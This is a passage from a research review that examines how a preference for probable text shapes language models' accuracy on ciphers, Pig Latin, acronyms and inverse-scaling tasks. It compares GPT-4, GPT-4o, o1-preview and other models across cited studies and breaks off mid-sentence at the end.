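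A preference for probable text does not explain how GPT-4 recovered from wrong letters in nonsense words in rot-13, which it did 19 times out of 84. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could decode rot-13 either by using the steps it had written or by going directly from the message to the answer, because it had memorised the cipher. In rot-4, it may have had only the written steps. GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen "xcbrouw" in rot-13 during training, so the direct method probably worked on letters or parts of words as well as on whole words.

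These counts cover only two of the 25 shifts. Prabhakar and colleagues report that GPT-4's final answers were generally less accurate than the words formed by joining the letters from its steps, and that this loss of accuracy was larger for improbable words. In the table, only the improbable words in rot-4 show such a loss, so repairs may be less common at other shifts.

Models also recover from faulty steps in tasks without ciphers. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks reasoning against a supplied text, found that 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. In one example, the model used a memorised fact instead of the supplied text, and the fact happened to be right. In another, the model corrected the problem in a later step. Only the first resembles a silent repair, because the correction in the second is written out.

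### What happens when the letters are hidden

Writing out the steps could help because the model uses the decoded letters to produce its final answer, or because a longer reply gives it more computation. To separate these explanations, Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In another version, they first showed GPT-4 a fully worked example, then the same example with asterisks, and told it to think of the correct letter each time without writing it down.

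Both versions removed the benefit. GPT-4 did about as badly as when it gave only the answer, so the benefit depended on having the letters in its reply. Many of its answers were now words such as "encryption", "decoded" and "Instagram", similar to "decryption" in its rot-2 answers.

The solved example in the prompt mattered much less. Prabhakar and colleagues replaced its decoded letters with random ones, and in another test they described rot-13 but showed an example in rot-14. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed in either case. GPT-4 seems to have used the example to work out how to lay out its reply rather than how to decode the letters.

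Writing down the rule is also less useful than writing down the letters of the answer. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to write a table of letter mappings before it decoded or encoded a text. The mappings were correct, but at a shift of 6, GPT-4o produced the right text for only 10% of ordinary phrases and none of the nonsense words.

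### GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1

GPT-4o usually decoded letter by letter without a request to do so. Musawi and Lu gave it 25 ordinary phrases, such as "good deeds bring joy", and 25 strings of nonsense words, such as "olksad twuqwej". With these written steps, it decoded the following shares correctly in December 2024:

| Shift | Ordinary phrases | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
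| 9 | 68% | 32% |

The gap therefore extends beyond GPT-4 and beyond single words. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how some ordinary words look when their letters are shifted by 3. That could explain its perfect score on those phrases, but it doesn't explain one of the errors they print. GPT-4o correctly listed all twelve letters of the hidden text, "rakibo zlmqwe", but then gave its answer as "ranker zlmqwe".

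"Ranker" is an English word with the same length and first two letters as "rakibo", so this looks like a preference for probable text. The enciphered word, "udnler", also ends in "er", which may have contributed. GPT-4o got "zlmqwe" right even though it is just as strange, perhaps because no English word is close to it.

A model can also follow the steps correctly and then write a wrong string that is no closer to a real word. Musawi and Lu asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to encode the same text five times. The correct answer was "udnler coptzh", and all five attempts were wrong. Four swapped two neighbouring letters, as in "copthz", and the other replaced a t with an s. None of these errors produced a more familiar word, so R1 probably had trouble putting the letters together.

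Poor assembly could also explain some of GPT-4's errors in rot-4, because the improbable words consisted of unusual tokens. The published counts show only that 14 answers were wrong. A list of those answers would help distinguish this cause from a prior, because a prior should produce real words, while poor assembly should produce misspelled nonsense.

The experiment has other limits. It used one task, with a single solved example in each prompt, and the bottom bin contained no real words.

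### Answers that follow the last line

A final answer can depart from the steps because of something else in the text. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave open models school-level maths problems together with finished solutions. The steps were correct, but Garcia had changed the last line to state a wrong number. The models then had to give the answer:

| Model | Gave the correct number | Gave the wrong number from the last line |
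|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 98% |
| Phi-4 14B | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94% | 1% |

The wrong number affected the two larger models much less than the three smaller ones, but the smaller models were also given a more strongly worded wrong answer.

Garcia also tried the reverse, putting errors in the steps and the correct number in the last line. Qwen 2.5 3B then answered correctly 95% of the time and Qwen3 8B 99%. For these small models, the stated answer mattered far more than the reasoning before it.

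The wrong numbers were close to the right ones, so they were probably about as common in ordinary text. The models seem to have repeated them because the numbers appeared in the preceding text, rather than because of a general preference for common strings. Such copying cannot explain GPT-4's errors on ciphers, since its steps listed only letters, with no complete word before the final answer. The result still shows that a mismatch between steps and answer is not enough to establish an output prior.

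Another possibility is that a model chooses its answer first and then writes steps to justify it. Garcia found that models writing their own solutions had settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar check on a model trained to answer medical exam questions. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each step, added the words "The answer is (", and measured how probable each option was. The results ruled out the simple version of this explanation, in which the model picks an option in advance and the reasoning has no effect on it.

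The same method would work well for ciphers. After each decoded letter, researchers could measure the probability of the correct word and of its most common neighbour. If "ranker" was already more probable than "rakibo" after the letters r and a, and remained so after the k, i, b and o, writing out the letters would not have overcome the earlier preference.

### Prior preferences and borrowed reasoning

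One way to test whether a model's preferences compete with written reasoning is to give it another model's reasoning. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) did this with small open models and multiple-choice questions. They first measured how confident each model was when it answered without reasoning, then selected questions where the borrowed reasoning supported a different option.

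On everyday knowledge questions, OLMo 2 7B followed Mistral 7B's reasoning 78% of the time when it was unsure of its own answer, but only 50% of the time when it was confident. Mistral followed OLMo's reasoning 83% of the time when unsure and 51% when confident. The models therefore often stuck with a strong initial preference when given an argument against it, even though the researchers kept only reasoning that contained enough information to answer the question.

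The preferences also affected the reasoning that models wrote. When Mistral was confident, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options and tended to support the answer it already favoured. As its confidence in wrong answers grew, most of the added errors came from the reasoning rather than from failing to follow it. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on rot-4 and rot-13, where the probability of the word hardly affected the letters in its written steps but strongly affected the final answer. This is probably because a cipher fixes every step, while a question about everyday life lets a model choose which facts to mention.

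Larger models trained to reason follow reasoning written by other models much more closely. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) exchanged reasoning texts among seven such models. The questions were about how two or three short statements relate to each other, and 100 people had answered each one, often disagreeing. Accuracy was almost the same whichever model read a given set of texts, and the source of the texts explained about 99% of the variation.

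Written reasoning largely determined which answer a model ranked first, but it had much less influence on the order of the other options, which the model's own preferences still affected. On the two sets of questions with three options, differences between the models that read the reasoning accounted for 71% and 82% of the variation in how well their rankings matched people's.

Most of the reasoning's influence on accuracy came near the end. On one set of questions, the first 70% of the text explained 18% of the variation, the first 90% explained 65%, and the full text explained 99.5%. Chen and colleagues point out that these texts often end by stating a conclusion, so the models may have been following the stated answer, as the small models did in Garcia's experiment.

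In both exchange experiments, the model chose from a few options, and preferring one option is different from preferring a probable string. The experiments therefore cannot show whether reasoning models still turn correct letters into a more common word. Exchanging reasoning in a cipher task would test this more directly. If researchers gave a model correct letters from another source, any remaining gap in accuracy between common and improbable words would have to arise after the decoding.

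## Does the gap shrink with larger models and reasoning training?

More capable models make fewer mistakes on both probable and improbable answers. The accuracy gap has narrowed on some tests but not on others, and whether it has narrowed can depend on the measure used.

### Percentage points and odds ratios

The gap in percentage points depends partly on how hard the test is, since a model that gets every answer right or every answer wrong has no gap. The odds ratio is less affected by difficulty. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 75% means odds of 3. The odds ratio is the odds on probable answers divided by the odds on improbable ones, and a ratio of 1 means there is no difference.

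GPT-4's scores of 51% and 13% on rot-13 give an odds ratio of about 7. Suppose that several models all had an odds ratio of exactly 7 but differed in overall ability:

| Accuracy on improbable answers | Accuracy on probable answers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6% | 5.6 |
| 13% | 51.1% | 38.1 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 37.5 |
| 90% | 98.4% | 8.4 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

Probability has the same effect in every row when measured by the odds ratio, but the gap in percentage points grows and then almost disappears. A model that scores 99% could therefore still be as biased towards probable text as GPT-4 was.

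Two comparisons between real models point in opposite directions:

| Task and model | Probable answers | Improbable answers | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 39% | 18% | 21 | 2.9 |
| Acronyms, GPT-4 | 76% | 67% | 9 | 1.6 |
| Rot-13, GPT-4 | 51% | 13% | 38 | 7 |
| Rot-13, o1-preview | 92% | 47% | 45 | 13 |

On acronyms, both measures of the gap fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Each score comes from 1,000 word lists, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. On rot-13, o1-preview was far more accurate than GPT-4, but both measures rose. Each set had 100 sentences, so chance could easily explain the rise, and these scores show only that the gap was still large.

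The odds ratio on rot-13 was higher for o1-preview than for GPT-4 because most of the improvement was on ordinary sentences. The newer model made 84% fewer mistakes on those and 39% fewer on the shuffled ones.

The size of the gap also depends on whether whole sentences or single tokens are scored. If errors were independent across the 20 or so tokens in each answer, GPT-4 would have got 3.4% of tokens wrong in ordinary sentences and 9.8% in shuffled ones, compared with 0.4% and 3.8% for o1-preview. The gap per token would then have halved, from about 6.5 points to 3.3, although the gap per sentence rose.

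Percentage points are more useful for predicting how often a model will fail, while the odds ratio better shows how strongly probability affects the model. But the odds ratio becomes unstable when accuracy is near 100%. One more mistake on the ordinary sentences would have lowered o1-preview's ratio from 13 to about 11, and one fewer would have raised it to 15.

Neither comparison isolates a single cause. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in more than size. In the rot-13 comparison, GPT-4 had to answer directly while o1-preview wrote out its reasoning first, so any difference in accuracy could come from reasoning training, from writing more, or from both.

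### The o1-preview study

The o1-preview scores come from *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (October 2024), in which McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested the model on shift ciphers, Pig Latin, article swapping and reversed lists of words. They left out the tasks with many examples because each query was fairly expensive. The model was more accurate when the correct answer was probable in all four tasks. It often did better than the earlier models, especially at article swapping.

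OpenAI hides o1-preview's chain of thought from users but reports how many tokens it contains. In all four tasks, the model tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable. Token counts can reveal a difference in difficulty even when accuracy is close to 100%.

The token count does not show what the model used the extra tokens for, but it may have used them to question its own answers. Musawi and Lu found that two reasoning models with visible chains of thought, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, often questioned their decodings of nonsense words because the results made no sense in English. QwQ-32B decoded none of the nonsense correctly at shifts of 3, 6 or 9, and it often reached the token limit before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 correctly decoded the one message it was given, after a long chain of thought.

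McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which probability could affect a reasoning model. It could favour probable text as it generates each word, as other language models do. It could also favour a plausible answer when it compares several lines of reasoning, for example by rejecting a correct decoding because it looks like nonsense. Rechecking a strange result is often sensible, since most messages make sense, but it uses tokens and can lead the model away from the right answer.

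McCoy and colleagues also compared common and rare versions of five tasks. Earlier models had done much worse on at least some of the rare versions, but o1-preview did about equally well on both. For example, it scored 100% on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9% on those made from second letters. Scores this high could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder.

The sorting task used lists in which every word began with the letter i, so the model had to compare at least the first two letters of each word. On these lists, it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. The cipher task compared rot-13 with the much rarer rot-12 on sentences at three levels of probability. Accuracy was about the same for both ciphers on high-probability sentences, but higher for rot-13 on medium- and low-probability sentences.

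These results fit the Bayesian prediction that an improbable answer lowers accuracy more when the rule is rare. GPT-4's scores on rot-2 were too low to test this prediction. However, a ceiling effect may have contributed to the results, because accuracy on the most probable sentences was already above 90%.

The token counts give mixed evidence about rare tasks. The model used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common versions, even though its accuracy was almost the same on both. In the other three tasks, the token counts for the two versions were nearly identical.

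### When larger models did worse

In some tasks, larger models have followed the prompt less often than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest to find tasks on which models get worse as they grow. The contest received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. In three of the winning tasks, the correct answer competes with something the model has learned from its training text:

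| Task | What the prompt asks for | Correct answer | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence that contains a typing error | "prios" | "priors" |
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | "heavy" | "fonder" |
| Redefine | Give the first digit of π after redefining π as 462 | 4 | 3 |

The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two answers, so guessing would score 50%. Small models usually repeated the typing error, while larger ones corrected it more often. In Memo Trap, most model families got steadily worse with size. GPT-4 scored below 50% and below every GPT-3 model. In Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest.

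Resisting Correction and Memo Trap are the most similar to the cipher experiments, because the correct answer makes an improbable sentence. Redefine is more like base-9 arithmetic, because 3 and 4 are both common digits and the competing answer comes from a familiar fact.

Training models to follow instructions did not solve the problem. Accuracy on Resisting Correction fell more steeply with model size in two families that had received such training. The task came from a contest that rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger models do worse, so the contest cannot show how common such tasks are. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on ciphers and acronyms.

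Bayes' rule offers one explanation for why accuracy might fall with size and later recover. A small model may not know the saying about absence, so "fonder" hardly competes with "heavy". A larger model knows the saying well but may not yet follow instructions reliably. With invented numbers:

| Model | The saying favours "fonder" by | The instruction favours "heavy" by | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
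| Small | 2 to 1 | 5 to 1 | "heavy" |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 | 50 to 1 | "fonder" |
| Large | 2,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | "heavy" |

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found recoveries of this kind in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, which tested Google's PaLM models on the same 11 tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose again on six tasks, including Resisting Correction and Memo Trap, but it kept falling on Redefine.

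Wei and colleagues speculate that medium-sized models are able to do an easier but wrong task, such as completing a familiar saying, and that the largest models can ignore that task. The recovery was incomplete. On Resisting Correction, for example, the largest PaLM model did about as well as the smallest, or worse.

With one solved example in the prompt, accuracy on Redefine no longer fell as model size increased. When the example also included reasoning steps, the largest model gained about six more points on Redefine, and all but the smallest model improved on Memo Trap.

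*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the contest tasks, varying how long the models reasoned rather than their size. All three did better on Resisting Correction when they reasoned more. On Memo Trap, more reasoning helped o3 and o4-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when it used extended reasoning, and reasoning for even longer made little further difference. On Redefine, Claude Sonnet 4 improved with more reasoning, while the other two hardly changed.

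These results suggest that reasoning models may handle an improbable answer better when the prompt states it. The results may not carry over to ciphers, where the model has to work out the answer. Users cannot switch off reasoning in o3 and o4-mini, so only Claude Sonnet 4 has a score without reasoning.

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy when a prompt contains irrelevant information. In one of Gema and colleagues' own tasks, the prompt mentioned an apple and an orange, added unrelated mathematics and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. The correct answer was always 2, so the drop cannot have been caused by the answer being improbable.

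### Ordinary and unusual text in newer cipher tests

In Musawi and Lu's benchmark, GPT-4o's odds of decoding a message correctly were 6 times as high for ordinary phrases as for nonsense words at a shift of 6, and about 4.5 times as high at a shift of 9. These ratios are imprecise because there were only 25 messages of each kind, but the gap was clearly still large in a newer model that wrote out its steps.

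The gap was widest at a shift of 3, but output probability may not explain all of it. When GPT-4o encoded the same texts, it got 64% of the ordinary phrases right and only 4% of the nonsense, even though the correct output was gibberish for both. Familiar input must have helped, which supports Musawi and Lu's suggestion that GPT-4o had memorised some common words at this shift.

Musawi and Lu also checked the first three characters of GPT-4o's answers. Averaging their results over shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12, with encoding and decoding combined, gives:

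| Character | Ordinary text | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| Second | 91% | 84% |
| Third | 84% | 72% |

GPT-4o was no worse on the first letter of nonsense than on the first letter of ordinary text, but a gap appeared at the second letter and grew at the third. An output prior could produce this pattern, because the first letters of a word make some continuations much more likely than others. Separate scores for decoding would be better evidence, since an encoded answer looks like gibberish whether the original text was ordinary or nonsense.

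Most of the open models in the benchmark were too weak to reveal a gap. Neither Llama 3.1 model nor the smaller Qwen 2.5 model got any text completely right, whether ordinary or nonsense. For the larger Qwen 2.5 model, the direction of the gap depended on the metric. With an open-ended prompt and a shift of 3, it got 14% of ordinary texts and 4% of nonsense texts completely right. But its character error rate, which measures how much of an answer needs correcting, was worse on ordinary texts (56%) than on nonsense texts (48%). This may be because, when the model fails on an ordinary phrase, it writes a different fluent phrase that shares few letters with the correct one.

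Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, tested 18 models on a wider range of ciphers. They enciphered 262 invented private records, such as a person's date of birth and passport number, in nine different ways. They compared short texts with long ones and encrypted letters with encrypted letters and numbers, but not ordinary sentences with improbable ones. The nearest comparison used 40 texts to which a Llama model gave a high average probability per token. Li and colleagues added noise to these texts, which made them less predictable:

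| Model | Original texts | Texts with noise | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.2% | 25.1% | 34 | 4.3 |
| o1-mini | 24.3% | 5.8% | 18 | 5.2 |

The noise lowered accuracy by almost twice as many percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, as for the reasoning model o1-mini. But the effect was slightly larger for o1-mini when measured by the odds ratio. Neither figure isolates the effect of output probability, because noise can also change how the text splits into tokens and make the text harder to copy or rearrange.

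Reasoning models did not always do better on the benchmark as a whole. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 45%, ahead of the reasoning models o1 (41%) and DeepSeek-R1 (26%). On rot-13 alone, Claude scored 83%, o1 60% and DeepSeek-R1 73%. But the models had to work out the cipher from three solved examples, so the scores also reflect how well they identified the rule. When the prompt named the cipher, DeepSeek-R1 gained 32 points, o1-mini 14 and Claude 5.

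A preference for ordinary text seems to have contributed to the errors. Li and colleagues report that models often wrote a synonym of the correct word, as if they had decoded part of the text and guessed the rest from its meaning. In a comparison of three chat models and three reasoning models, added, missing or rearranged words made up a larger share of the chat models' errors than of the reasoning models'. Reasoning training may reduce this kind of rewriting. But the reasoning models also made a larger share of their errors in working out the rule, which would make rewriting a smaller share even if it happened just as often.

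A newer model can still fail on a harder cipher. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) used a scrambled alphabet to replace the letters of real languages, creating languages that a model had never seen. They report that models could not undo the substitution, even with step-by-step instructions. Their main experiments used GPT-5.1. They did not compare probable messages with improbable ones, so their results don't measure the gap.

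### Running code

Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a Python function for the cipher and then give the answer itself. When they ran the functions, every one produced the correct output for both ordinary text and nonsense, at every shift. GPT-4o's own answers were no better than with the other prompts, and they were still more accurate for ordinary text than for nonsense.

A model that runs code could still make mistakes before or after the program runs. It has to copy the message into the program, enter the right shift and copy the result into its reply. Current models copy random letters almost perfectly, so these steps should rarely fail on a short message. However, a model could "correct" a strange result when reporting it, so a test of code execution should compare the program's output with the final reply.

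McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components such as Python to language models, because ordinary code does not rely on probabilistic judgements. That may be enough for someone who only needs the decoded message. It would not show that the model itself had become less sensitive to probability, so researchers measuring the gap should turn such tools off.

### What a test of current models would need

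The o1-preview study seems to be the latest direct repeat of the original tests. There is no good estimate of the gap in today's leading reasoning models, with or without code, and the results from 2023 to 2025 are a poor basis for guessing its size.

Repeating the tests with the original sentences might not show whether the gap has shrunk. If a model scored close to 100% on both ordinary and shuffled sentences, its odds ratio could be 1 or 7. Detecting a ratio of 7 when accuracy on the shuffled sentences is 99% would require over a thousand sentences in each set. The same uncertainty applies to reasoning models' near-perfect scores at counting letters in single words.

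Longer messages would help, because even strong models make mistakes when the answer is long enough. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and other models on tasks with one correct output, such as arithmetic problems, without tools. Accuracy stayed high for short outputs but dropped sharply beyond a certain length. Researchers could find that length for each model and compare probable and improbable messages at that length, where scores are far from both 0% and 100%. They would have to avoid long runs of repeated symbols, which cause copying errors for other reasons.

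They would also need a generous token limit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of long step-by-step problems, used a limit of 8,192 visible tokens per answer and acknowledges that this may explain part of the fall in accuracy on the longest problems. A limit could distort a test of output probability even more. If a model uses more tokens on improbable answers, as o1-preview did, it will run out more often on those. The unfinished replies will look like decoding errors, so researchers should count them separately.

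## Can a model's errors show how it represents the task?

GPT-4 decoded ordinary rot-13 sentences far more accurately than improbable ones, and at least two mechanisms could produce that result.

The model may apply a general rule for moving letters back through the alphabet, with occasional mistakes. An output prior then biases the answer towards ordinary text, which corrects many of the mistakes in common words but also changes some correctly decoded rare words into common ones.

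Alternatively, the model may have no rule for letters. It may have memorized from its training text that "gvzr" stands for "time" and "urer" for "here". McCoy and colleagues give the example of "time" and "emit", which contain the same four letters. The two words would be equally easy for a model that used a letter rule. But "time" probably appears in rot-13 more often than "emit" in the training text, so a model that memorizes words is more likely to have learned it.

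### Two mechanisms with the same accuracy curve

Suppose that a model with a letter rule reads 60% of words correctly, whether they are common or rare, before the prior has any influence. If the prior then spoils a share s of the correct readings and repairs a share h of the wrong ones, the model's final accuracy is

0.60 × (1 − s) + 0.40 × h

A model might get 60% of answers right without the prior. For common words, the prior might spoil none of the right answers and correct 75% of the wrong ones, which raises accuracy to 90%. For less common words, it might spoil 10% of the right answers and correct 15% of the wrong ones, which leaves accuracy at 60%. For rare words, it might spoil half of the right answers and correct none of the wrong ones, which lowers accuracy to 30%.

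Now suppose that a second model has no rule but remembers the rot-13 forms of 90% of common words, 60% of less common words and 30% of rare ones. With these invented numbers, the two models compare as follows:

| Words | Decoding, rule and prior | Decoding, remembered words | Encoding, rule and prior | Encoding, remembered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Less common | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
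| Rare | 30% | 30% | 60% | 30% |

The two models have identical decoding scores. Testing more words would not distinguish them, because a model that relies on remembered pairs can match any accuracy curve if it remembers the right share of words at each probability level. The models differ only when they encode. Remembered pairs should help with both encoding and decoding, while a preference for ordinary text is little use when the correct output is gibberish.

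### Encoding against decoding

Comparing a task with its inverse can be unfair, since one direction may be harder. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than factoring their product. Rot-13 avoids this problem because it is its own inverse, so the same 13 pairs of letters (a and n, b and o, and so on) are enough for both encoding and decoding. McCoy and colleagues add that people usually encode by counting forwards and decode by counting backwards, which should, if anything, make encoding slightly easier.

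GPT-4 nevertheless decoded 51% of ordinary sentences and encoded only 21%. The greater number of tokens in enciphered text could explain that difference by itself, so it is more informative to ask whether the commonness of the English matters in each direction:

| Task | English is the answer (ordinary → shuffled) | English is the input (ordinary → shuffled) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 97% → 53% | No significant effect (p = 0.80) |
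| Pig Latin | 83% → 28% | No significant effect (p = 0.88) |
| Rot-13 | 51% → 13% | 21% → 11% (p < 0.05) |

GPT-4's results on reversal and Pig Latin fit an output prior. It was much more accurate with common English than with rare English when it had to write the English, but there was no clear difference when it only had to read it. The drop in accuracy from 97% to 86% when GPT-4 had to write an ordinary sentence backwards also fits an output prior.

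Neither mechanism perfectly fits GPT-4's rot-13 results. An output prior alone predicts that encoding accuracy won't fall for less probable sentences, because the encoded answer is always gibberish. A store of words predicts a larger fall than GPT-4 showed. If writing gibberish caused the same extra losses for all sentences, the store would reduce the encoding score in the same proportion as the decoding score, from 21% to about 5%. GPT-4 scored 11%, but with 100 sentences in each set, the difference between 11% and 5% could be due to chance.

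If GPT-4 relies on remembering individual words in rot-13, shuffling the words in a sentence should not affect its accuracy. The encoding results fit this explanation, since accuracy fell from 21% to 10% when the words changed and was 11% after shuffling. In decoding, however, accuracy fell further when the correct answer was a shuffled sentence. Remembered words may therefore explain some of GPT-4's ability to use rot-13, but they cannot explain the whole gap in decoding.

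The comparison between encoding and decoding has two weaknesses. A model may have learned a word and its coded form in only one direction, for example from web pages that always give the coded word first. An output prior may also help encoding a little, because some coded strings are more common than others. "Gur", which is "the" in rot-13, must appear in almost every long message that people post in rot-13.

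Writing out the steps substantially improved GPT-4's decoding but seemed to make its encoding worse. If the steps helped only by giving the model the right letters, they should have helped in both directions. When decoding, however, GPT-4 can recognise an English word with one wrong letter and correct it, which it cannot do when encoding because the answer is gibberish.

### Birthdays, where only memory can work

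The birthday test measures accuracy when a model has to depend on memory. McCoy and colleagues divided public figures into four groups by how often web pages mention them, then asked models for each person's full date of birth. GPT-4 was right for 99% of people in the most frequently mentioned group and 23% in the least mentioned. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 99% and 9%.

These differences have little to do with output probability, because one full date is about as common as another. Guessing cannot explain the correct answers either, because a random guess within the right 50-year period would have only about one chance in 18,000 of naming the right day. When GPT-4 was wrong, it sometimes still got part of the date right. For example, it gave Jacques Hanegraaf's birthday as November 16, 1960, but he was born on December 14 of that year.

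The effect of a rare input was much smaller when GPT-4 encoded rot-13. Its accuracy on whole sentences fell from 21% to 11%. If each sentence had about 17 words and the errors were independent, its accuracy on single words fell only from about 91% to 88%. This may not mean that memory plays a small part in rot-13, because words such as "jungle" and "climbing" appear in text far more often than the name of a little-known public figure. A fairer test would use words as rare as those names. If the model's accuracy then collapsed as it did on birthdays, it would probably be relying on remembered words.

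### What the wrong answers look like

GPT-4 often replaces an odd word with a more ordinary one, an error that could come from either an output prior or a store of memorized words. If the store lacks "bjy", the rot-13 form of "owl", the model might use the closest entry, such as "bja", which stands for "own". A shift cipher changes each letter separately, so two words that differ by one letter still differ by one letter after encoding. The closest stored word is therefore often the same word that a prior would favour.

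Changing the rest of the sentence would distinguish between the two explanations. If the model uses a prior that depends on context, it should be more likely to produce "own" after "a bridge of their" and "owl" in a sentence about birds, whereas if it uses a store of separate words, it should produce the same answer in both.

Some errors seem to come from units smaller than a word. When GPT-4 encoded "In a word, governance has been frustrating daily" in rot-13, it made mistakes in the last three long or unusual words, which decode to "govance", "frustring" and "dayly". These are correct encodings of misspelled words, with letters left out of the first two and one letter changed in the third. Miscounting through the alphabet would be more likely to produce unrelated letters, while recalling whole words should either succeed or produce a different word. GPT-4 may have remembered how to encode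 pieces of words such as "ance". A single sentence is weak evidence for this, but a large collection of such errors would be informative.

GPT-4 made a similar error in decoding when it wrote "dependable" instead of "deplorable". The two words have the same length, the same first three letters and the same last four. A preference for probable text does not easily explain this mistake, since "The situation is quite deplorable" is surely the more natural sentence.

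The clearest evidence of a letter rule comes from a different cipher. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to replace each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard, so that "Hello" becomes "Jraap". They told it to write out the replacement for every letter. GPT-4 encoded no sentences correctly, but its errors in one printed example are strikingly regular:

| Letter | Times it appears | Correct replacement | What GPT-4 wrote every time |
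|---|---|---|---|
| s | 3 | d | a |
| n | 2 | m | b |
| m | 2 | z | a comma |

GPT-4 replaced s and n with the letters to their left on the keyboard instead of the letters to their right. The comma is to the right of m on a real keyboard, but the instructions said to go back to the start of the row when no letter came next. GPT-4 made the same wrong replacements in different words, as one would expect if it used a table of letters with a few incorrect entries. Neither remembered words nor a preference for ordinary text would produce this pattern.

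When the prompt listed the correct replacement for every letter, GPT-4's answers typically contained only four wrong characters, although 12% of the sentences were entirely correct. GPT-4 could therefore apply a rule to unfamiliar strings, but not reliably. Because it wrote out its steps in this test, the result is weaker evidence of how it decodes rot-13 without them.

### Shifts the model has rarely seen

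A general rule for shifting letters should work for new shifts. When GPT-4 answered directly, it did well only on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which is strong evidence against a usable rule for moving letters any number of places. It isn't evidence that GPT-4 had memorised whole words, because a model could instead know that a stands for n, b for o and so on. That would let it decode any rot-13 message but wouldn't help with rot-12. For that one shift, a stored table of letter pairs gives the same answers as a rule.

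Other results suggest that the ability to transfer to rare shifts differs between models and prompts. McCoy and colleagues found that Claude 3 performed well on some rare shifts, though it was still unusually accurate on rot-13. They suggest that it had a more general method than the other models. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, its accuracy on rot-2 was no longer significantly below its accuracy on rot-13 (p = 0.22), but it still did much worse on rot-12 than on rot-13. A general rule with some noise could explain the success on rot-2, since moving a letter two places takes few steps, but it can't explain why rot-13 was easier than rot-12.

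Even a partly correct answer to a rare shift does not show that the model used the shift. In a test of GPT-4's chat interface, the hidden rot-10 message began "Those who understand the region will get". GPT-4 answered "After you understand the method used for". All seven words have the right length, and two are correct. The cipher preserves the unusual pattern of repeated letters in "understand", so GPT-4 could have recognised the word from that pattern, as people do in word puzzles. Its working began with the letters "a", "i", "m", "w" and "e", which spell neither "Those" nor "After".

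Asking GPT-4 which questions it found difficult did not help explain its errors. McCoy and colleagues chose 15 counting, article-swapping and rot-10 questions that it had answered incorrectly and asked it to rate how hard each one was from 1 to 10. GPT-4 rated every question a 1.

### Choosing between two answers

A model might recognise the right answer but still fail to write it. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared writing an answer with choosing one. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people first think it costs $3. In the choosing version, the model passed if it gave "$1.50" a higher average log probability per token than "$3".

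Models did better at choosing the answer than at writing it, especially smaller models and those with less training. Hu and Frank point out that both tests use the same probabilities. For a model to write the answer, the correct string must be more probable than every other string, or come up when the software picks tokens at random, while for a model to choose it, the string must only be more probable than the other options provided. How the software picks tokens can change accuracy greatly. Prabhakar and colleagues report that GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13 with written steps was 30% when it always took the most probable token, but 0.33% when it picked tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

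Asking a model to choose between answers does not remove the influence of an output prior. Hu and Frank mention a study by West and colleagues in which models were better at producing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately tempting. A cipher test that offered "hero" and "here" would have the same problem. If a model writes "here" because that word is more probable, it will also choose "here" when researchers compare the two probabilities.

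Comparing the model's preferences across two messages would remove it. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

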